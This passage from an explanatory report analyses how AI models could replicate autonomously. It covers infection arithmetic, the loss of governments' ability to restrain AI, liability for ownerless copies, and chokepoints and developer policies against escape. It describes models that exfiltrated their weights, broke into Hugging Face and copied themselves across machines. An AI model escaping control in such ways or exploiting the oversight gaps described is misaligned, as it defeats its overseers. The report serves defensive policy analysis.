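In another combination, text that spreads between agents could help weights spread, and vice versa. Matsuoka gives an example, with invented figures, of two groups of agents that infect each other. Before someone removes it, each networked agent infects an average of 0.75 other networked agents and 0.40 isolated ones. Each isolated agent infects an average of 0.45 other isolated agents and 0.55 networked ones. Within either group, each agent infects fewer than one other on average, so an infection confined to that group would die out.

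Together they sustain it. One infected networked agent starts a line of 1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + …, or 4 networked agents in total. These infect 4 × 0.40 = 1.6 isolated agents, whose own lines add up to 1.6 ÷ (1 − 0.45) = 2.9. Those in turn infect

2.9 × 0.55 = 1.6 networked agents.

Each networked agent therefore leads, by way of the isolated group, to 1.6 new networked lines, and the infection grows.

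The same could happen if some agents in a population relied on a provider's model and others ran an open one on hijacked machines. The provider would count only new accounts, and the machines' owners would count only new infections. Each might see less than one new case per existing case and expect the problem to fade, even while the population as a whole sustained itself. Nobody has publicly reported a population that sustained itself this way.

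### Why replication alone is not a catastrophe

A copy starts with only the skills of the original. A million copies of a model that writes clumsy scam emails would send them in large numbers, which would be expensive and unpleasant but would not threaten a country. *The Closing Window* takes replication very seriously, but accepts that some self-running systems might spread widely while remaining far from able to cause large-scale harm. Weak hardware would also limit any population of copies confined to household devices.

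*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls autonomous replication an existential risk because it could make the loss of human control over AI systems permanent. But people can lose control of one system without losing control of events more broadly. Police never permanently eliminated the Emotet malware, for example, yet society kept functioning.

The argument is stronger where it assumes that the system keeps improving as it spreads. A population with fixed weights should fall behind as defenders get better models, whereas one that adopts each new open-weight model, or trains its own successors, might keep up. Some of the paper's reassurance is also out of date. It compared a threshold of weeks-long tasks with GPT-5, which could complete software tasks of about 2 hours 17 minutes half the time, but Claude Mythos Preview has since completed far longer ones.

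Each severe outcome needs something more than copies:

- **A destructive wave of cyberattacks** would need the skill to enter well-defended systems faster than people can repair them, and access to something important, such as hospitals or power supplies. This is the shortest step from a nuisance, because a worm already needs some skill at breaking in.
- **A biological attack** would need specialist knowledge, materials and laboratory work. Running more copies does not provide the last two.
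- **A lasting loss of control** would need copies that keep working towards a shared goal (which identical weights don't guarantee), a steady supply of money and computing power, and the ability to survive a determined effort by governments.
- **A seizure of power with loyal models** would need no replicator at all. The models would need real authority, for example in an army or a police force, and overseers who failed to notice whom they served.

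*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that a rogue AI could threaten the United States on the scale of a hostile state. This argument depends on the AI being able to deceive, persuade and build cyber or biological weapons as well as replicate. To judge the danger, a government therefore needs to know what each copy can do as well as how many copies there are.

### What governments could no longer do

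In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they decided they had to. He considers a plan in which governments could ban training above a set amount of computing and monitor the few places able to do it, since a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 processors to train. But running the finished model takes only a few processors, so once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to watch every small cluster that could run it.

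Barnett lists 15 ways to lose the option of restraint and rates five as almost impossible to reverse. Three of these concern dangerous models themselves:

1. A company develops one. Even if it deletes the model, it cannot prove this to rival states, because ordinary training leaves many copies and checkpoints on different machines.
2. Someone releases or steals the weights. Authorities might stop a small group from sharing them further, but could hardly confirm that no other copies existed.
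3. The model runs and copies itself without people. Barnett cites a report from the research organisation RAND on extreme responses, such as disabling electronics with a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse or shutting down the global internet, and doubts that even these would be certain to work.

Such responses would do so much damage that a government could hardly justify them against a nuisance population.

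The conclusion also depends on a broad definition of danger, which covers any model that could substantially help to build a catastrophic one, or that someone could modify to do so. Barnett treats existing models as safe enough to keep running, which is debatable when AI systems already write much of the leading companies' code. If an existing open-weight model meets the definition, part of the window has already closed.

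He claims that a catastrophically dangerous model could very likely run on a cluster too small for governments to monitor. He infers this from the size of models and does not measure how well authorities could find such clusters. The inference looks sound for a single cluster. At roughly 700 watts each, the 13 processors needed for a one-terabyte model draw about 9 kilowatts, similar to a home charger for an electric car, so their electricity use would not reveal them. The largest private models may need more.

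A huge population of rogue agents would be harder to hide. Longterm Wiki summarises an analysis in which METR found no decisive barrier to rogue agents multiplying to the equivalent of thousands or even millions of people, and argued that stealthy clusters would make shutting them down impractical. If each 13-processor cluster could run 100 agents at once (an invented figure), a million agents would need 10,000 clusters, with 130,000 processors drawing about 91 megawatts. That is more processors than Barnett's upper figure for training a frontier model. Most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, so somebody would have to buy, rent or steal the processors elsewhere, and many suppliers and owners would have a chance to notice.

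Hidden clusters therefore give more reason to worry about one leaked model with dangerous skills than about millions of concealed agents. A hundred AI agents with expert hacking skills, running on 13 processors, could do a lot of harm. Barnett also worries about models that can automate AI research, since they could make rapid progress without large training runs. A small cluster would limit that work, because testing new methods also takes processors.

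### Who answers for a copy that nobody owns?

After an accident, a court would usually look for the agent's owner. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes two weaknesses in this approach. Owners may escape liability by arguing that they neither controlled nor foresaw the agent's decision, or there may be no identifiable owner because the person has died or is hiding behind anonymous companies. Responsibility can be unclear even when the owner is known. In the case of the deleted mail server, the blame might fall on the person who made the request or on the owner, who had set no access controls. With an escaped copy on a hijacked television box, a court might also consider the developer, whoever released the copy, and the box's owner, even though that owner is a victim.

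Some people might want their agents to have no owner. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) discusses the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that nobody owns an agent created by another agent without human instructions. People could then renounce ownership, keep using the agent and avoid tax on its earnings.

Fagan would fill the gap with old property rules. An agent that investigators can trace would belong to its creator. If they cannot trace it, it would belong to whoever has exclusive use of the server it runs on. If it runs in a large company's cloud, it would belong to the first party to gain access and take custody of it. Governments or charities could pay a bounty for an agent that is worth less than it costs to capture.

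These rules work better for an abandoned but profitable online business than for a replicator. If applied literally to the television box, they could make the victim the owner. A bounty on every copy might tempt people to make more, and capturing one copy doesn't stop the others.

Arbel and colleagues would place agents in legal entities called A-corps. Like an ordinary company, an A-corp can own property, sign contracts and be sued, but AI systems run it. A register lists its human owners. To act for the A-corp, an agent must present a digital certificate, which a bank or supplier can check almost instantly. The agent in charge can give other agents narrower permissions, such as spending up to $100. Anything an agent does with a valid certificate counts as the A-corp's own act, so a victim would not have to work out which instance was at fault.

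This would largely solve the problem of tracing agents that use the system. It would also give the agents a reason to behave, since fines would take money they need for their goals. Compensation is less certain, because owners would normally lose only what they had invested. If an A-corp with $20,000 caused $2 million of damage (again invented figures), it could pay the victim at most 1 per cent of the loss. Courts could hold the owners personally liable in some cases, such as when they had committed fraud or given the A-corp too little money for its business.

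Escaped copies are the hardest case. Arbel and colleagues argue that a copy without an A-corp would be "effectively unbanked", since companies selling computing power would prefer customers they could sue. That would hinder a copy that rents its processors but not one that hijacks them. Arbel and colleagues also accept that voluntary registration would not be enough. People injured in accidents never chose to deal with the agent, some agents would lie about their identity, and some businesses would prefer secrecy or would rather not ask. Arbel and colleagues would eventually make registration compulsory for agents that act in public, and would punish businesses that fail to check.

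*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that every obligation attach to a legal person, and that an agent cut off from its owner lose its authority when its credential expires or it goes too long without checking in. Every system in the scheme would then reject the agent, but it could still run and deal with systems outside the scheme.

That paper leaves open whether the law should recognise such an agent as a person. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* treats an agent's lack of an owner as a reason to give it some default legal status. But a victim would gain little from suing the copy itself unless the copy had property a court could seize.

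## Where can each route be interrupted, and what do developers and governments require?

Every route has at least one step where people can interrupt it, but the safeguards differ greatly in cost and strength. Guarding a private model's weights is expensive and fails if they leak even once, while keeping an old version as a fallback costs little. Company policies and laws deal mainly with stolen weights and with AI that speeds up AI research. Their coverage of self-copying varies, and none of the main ones restricts an AI system's role in retiring other versions.

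### Weights

For a private model, the chokepoints are access to the weights file and the connection out of the building. RAND (2024), drawing on interviews with 32 experts, explains that the file is the best thing to guard because it holds the result of all the computing, data and research that went into the model. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but someone with the weights could run such a model for about half a cent per 1,000 tokens. A thief also needs the model's architecture, or overall design, but an engineer can memorize that.

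Few people need to read the whole file of model weights. Most staff only send the model questions, so a company can give them an interface that does not let them copy the weights. A limit on outgoing data can also make stealing a one-terabyte model take more than a week. The main difficulty is that customers expect the model to be online all the time, so the company can't simply disconnect the machines that hold it.

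According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, the company encrypts unreleased weights, requires several people to approve access, and by default restricts outgoing traffic from the places where its models run. It tightened these limits after its models broke into Hugging Face in July. The aim, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), is that one compromised program should not be enough to reach the internet or another internal network. Because of this work, OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-August. The barriers are mostly software, and the models that broke into Hugging Face had left their test network through a flaw that nobody knew about.

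Once a replicator is loose, the place to stop it is the next machine it tries to enter. Guan and colleagues point out that a patch for the flaw behind WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms that caused worldwide disruption in 2017, had been available for months before either struck. Installing it closed off that attack, but patching helps less against a worm that reasons about its targets, which can look for another way in.

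Network separation works against both kinds because it limits how many machines a copy can reach. In the earlier formula, R = N × p, if the success rate is one in three and each machine can reach only two others, R is at most 0.67 and the population dies out, even if nobody has patched anything. Separation is inconvenient because staff and software need some of those connections, and every exception the company grants raises N again.

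### Code

A harmful change to training software has to enter the codebase, so code review can stop it at that point. An Anthropic policy page (2026) describes plans from October 2024 that included mandatory review of production code and a record of origin for every software package. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists code review and the protection of model weights among the measures that can block an action.

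Human review takes many hours because AI writes so much code. If engineers merge eight times as much code as in 2024 and reviewers work the same hours, each line gets an eighth of the review time. A company could reserve careful human review for code that affects the next model, such as data filters and graders. If that code made up 10 per cent of all changes (an invented figure), reviewing it as thoroughly as in 2024 would take 8 × 0.1 = 0.8 times the 2024 review hours. Reviewers would still miss some well-disguised flaws, and an attacker would have a reason to hide the change in code that gets less careful review.

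Reviewing source code doesn't show whether the running program was built from it. To check this, engineers can use reproducible builds, which specify the exact version of every tool so that anyone who builds the same source gets the same file, bit for bit. Several teams can then build it separately and compare the results. Setting this up takes tedious engineering, and if every team uses the same corrupted compiler, their files will match but all be wrong. Wheeler's test, which uses a second compiler, was designed to detect this problem.

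Neither method can verify a model's weights, since two untampered training runs can produce different weights. A company can still record which code and data went into each checkpoint. These records won't prevent a fault, but engineers who find one will know which models to retrain.

### Training data

The equivalent safeguard for data is a record of where each document came from, including which model, if any, wrote it. If a teacher model turns out to be faulty, engineers can then remove its text and identify every student model that trained on it. A company can easily keep this record for data it generates itself. It is much harder to keep for text from the web, where nobody can reliably tell which documents a model wrote. The record also helps only once somebody suspects a source, and 250 poisoned documents may not raise suspicion.

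Developers can also choose a teacher and student with different base models. In experiments by Tang and colleagues, this greatly weakened the transfer of preferences through lists of numbers. But a developer often wants its own best model as the teacher, and a teacher from another company may have faults the developer has never studied. The safeguard is also less effective with ordinary prose, and it does not help when a company makes its new version by training the old one further.

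### Deployment

An agent needs a model, a server and accounts, and whoever supplies them can ask who is responsible for the agent. The basic safeguard is to give each agent an identity, a named owner and credentials that expire unless the owner renews them. With a 90-day limit, a forgotten agent would stop within three months instead of running for as long as somebody pays the bill. Agents should not be able to renew their own credentials, or give the agents they start credentials that outlast their own.

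Renewal takes people's time. A company with 10,000 agents and a 90-day limit would face about 110 renewals a day, and staff who handle that many will probably approve most of them without checking them. Some useful agents will stop because their owner is on holiday. If the company automates renewal, forgotten agents keep running. Expiry has no effect on systems that never check credentials, including hijacked machines.

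### Retirement

The important permission here is deletion. A company can let an AI module move users between versions, which people can reverse, but require a person to approve the deletion of any weights. It should also keep at least one older version where the module cannot change it. Anthropic's promise to preserve its released models partly meets this need, but an older version is a useful fallback only if engineers occasionally test that it still runs.

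Storage is cheap, so the main burdens are the tests and some delay. The approval should rest on at least one test that the module did not run. Preserving old versions also makes it harder to protect the weights, because each version is another file that could be stolen. A company can reduce that risk by keeping old versions offline, but returning them to service then takes longer.

### What remains after weights become public

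Publishing a model's weights removes several chokepoints. RAND notes that securing particular copies no longer has any value. Limits on outgoing data no longer matter, and the developer can't refuse a request, close an account or take the model out of use by withdrawing it from sale.

Other people and organizations control the remaining chokepoints. A copy needs processors, and to use someone else's it has to get into machines that their owners may have patched or isolated. If it rents servers instead, cloud companies and banks can check who the customer is. Companies that train on the model's output can record where that output came from. A public model library can take down the weights, which removes the easiest source for an agent trying to download them but doesn't affect the copies people already have.

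The decision to publish is therefore the developer's last chance to exercise much control. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats releasing weights as a change that can require a new safety assessment. It also tells testers to consider training the model further, as outsiders will be able to do, before measuring its abilities. Holding a model back hurts the researchers and small companies that rely on open models, and does little good if a rival has already published a similar one.

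### How developers' policies downgraded replication

Anthropic's first safety policy, in September 2023, made autonomous replication and adaptation a trigger for ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards. In October 2024 the company turned the trigger into a checkpoint. If a model reached it, Anthropic would test the model further and prepare stronger safeguards faster, but would not automatically have to apply them.

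The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the company had wanted some threshold in place while it developed a better sense of the threats, but then concluded that these abilities, at the levels it had first considered, did not require ASL-3. A critic in the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* complained that Anthropic had not explained the change. The complaint is partly fair, since the changelog gives the conclusion without the analysis behind it.

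Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped replication from the thresholds. The current version has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research. The document gives no separate reason for leaving replication out. It explains the rewrite as a whole by arguing that one developer cannot make the world safe alone, and that if a careful company paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic therefore separates what it plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not promise to follow the recommendations unilaterally.

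OpenAI moved in the same direction in April 2025, when it took replication out of a tracked category called Model Autonomy and made it a research category. A model that crosses a threshold in a tracked category needs safeguards before release, while research categories mostly call for further study. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI made the change because the threat models for replication were "not yet sufficiently mature", and said replication might qualify for tracking later.

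Air and colleagues criticised this indirectly in their May 2026 paper on replication tests, noting that replication no longer held back releases at OpenAI and had disappeared from Anthropic's ASL-3 thresholds. Their experiment weakens one possible defence of OpenAI's decision, because it shows that researchers can measure replication step by step.

The gap at OpenAI is narrower than this criticism suggests. Its research category covers only replication that causes severe harm without using abilities from a tracked category. An agent that hacks from machine to machine uses cyber abilities, which OpenAI still tracks. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. The gap is widest for an agent that earns money and rents its own servers.

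Anthropic's policy has no separate cyber threshold, so replication matters under it mainly as part of a wider misalignment risk. Anthropic's 2024 reasoning was sensible for the models of that time, which would have been poor at replicating themselves. It is less convincing for a model with expert hacking skills, and it would help if the company explained whether the reasoning still holds.

### Thresholds for AI that automates AI research

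These policies have shifted their emphasis from replication to automated research. A model reaches OpenAI's lower threshold, High, if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. OpenAI then requires stronger security. A model reaches the upper threshold, Critical, if it is a superhuman research agent or if it enables a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

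Anthropic uses two tests, and meeting either is enough. The first is whether its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is whether progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of AI, so that two years of progress fit into one. If more computing and better algorithms together bring a ninefold gain in a normal year, a doubled year brings an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

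Anthropic's speed test would therefore be met well before OpenAI's, but the consequences are weaker. Meeting it calls for a strong argument that the models have no dangerous goals and that neither outsiders nor employees can misuse them. Anthropic recommends that all developers make this argument, but commits to delaying its own work to do so only in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead.

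Both companies' tests are hard to apply. A LessWrong post, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, objects that OpenAI defines neither a generation of improvement nor "several months". It proposes halting when an independent body judges that models can complete two-month tasks half the time. It also calls the clause about specifying safeguards an escape hatch. The Critical level for cybersecurity has the same rule, and the Astra case shows how it can work. OpenAI slowed its training, strengthened its safeguards and prepared the model for release. Whether the clause served as an escape hatch or worked as intended depends on how good the safeguards are.

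Anthropic admits that its threshold has been hard to define. In July 2026 it clarified that steady progress would not meet the speed test, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI.

A speed test also misses sabotage, because a model could plant a fault in its successor while research moved at an ordinary pace. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI covers this better, because it applies to systems inside AI companies that could manipulate how their successors are trained and deployed, or the evidence about their safety. OpenAI has a research category for models that undermine safeguards, for example by planting weaknesses in the code.

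Companies can also pause without waiting for a threshold. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November. Such a pause keeps a new model from most customers, but does not by itself stop the company from using it to build the next one. *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes plans for a policy on the pace of research itself.

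### Laws and international proposals

The clearest statement against self-copying has no legal force. It came from Chinese and Western scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 and proposed several red lines for AI. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help. This red line covers both exact copies and successors of similar or greater ability. The statement's signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

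The statement's wording is very strict because it covers what a system is able to do. Under a literal reading, several open-weight models have already violated it in tests. The statement also does not define what counts as approval when AI does most of the work. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) took up the scientists' warning and proposed minimum safeguards for developers. The group included researchers from American and Chinese institutions.

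The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, requires signatories to assess the risk of losing control of a model. It lists self-replication and the autonomous creation or improvement of AI models as possible sources of that risk. Signatories must also report serious security breaches within five days, including any in which a model exfiltrates its own weights.

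California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is binding but narrower. Large developers must publish a safety framework that covers the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models internally. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control, but only where this could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must report the theft of weights if it results in death or injury. A model that copied itself and hurt nobody might therefore go unreported, unless it had also deceived its developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

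OpenAI wrote its governance framework to meet both sets of rules, and the framework again covers something close to replication. Its example for the highest of three loss-of-control levels is a model that can "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". OpenAI describes these levels as exploratory, except for the parts on self-improvement.

The newest proposal comes from Britain and does not yet bind anyone. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks, according to the Prime Minister's Office.

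| Rule or proposal | Binding? | Copying | Successors | AI's role in retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement | No | Yes, by name | Yes, if of similar or greater ability | Not covered |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but backed by a binding law | Yes, as a source of risk to assess | Yes, as a source of risk to assess | Not covered |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Only through theft of weights or loss of control | Only through risks from internal use | Not covered |
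| British proposal | No | Only through human control in general | Through the warning about self-improvement | Not covered |

Both binding laws also depend on how much computing went into a model. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and California's law starts at 10²⁶. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter per token. A model with 27 billion parameters, the size of the one that copied itself across four machines, would need

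6 × 27 billion × 36 trillion = 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations

if it trained on 36 trillion tokens (an assumed figure). That is a little over half the European threshold and about 6 per cent of California's. The thresholds make sense for finding the most capable models, but the easiest models to copy are small ones, and many of those fall below both.
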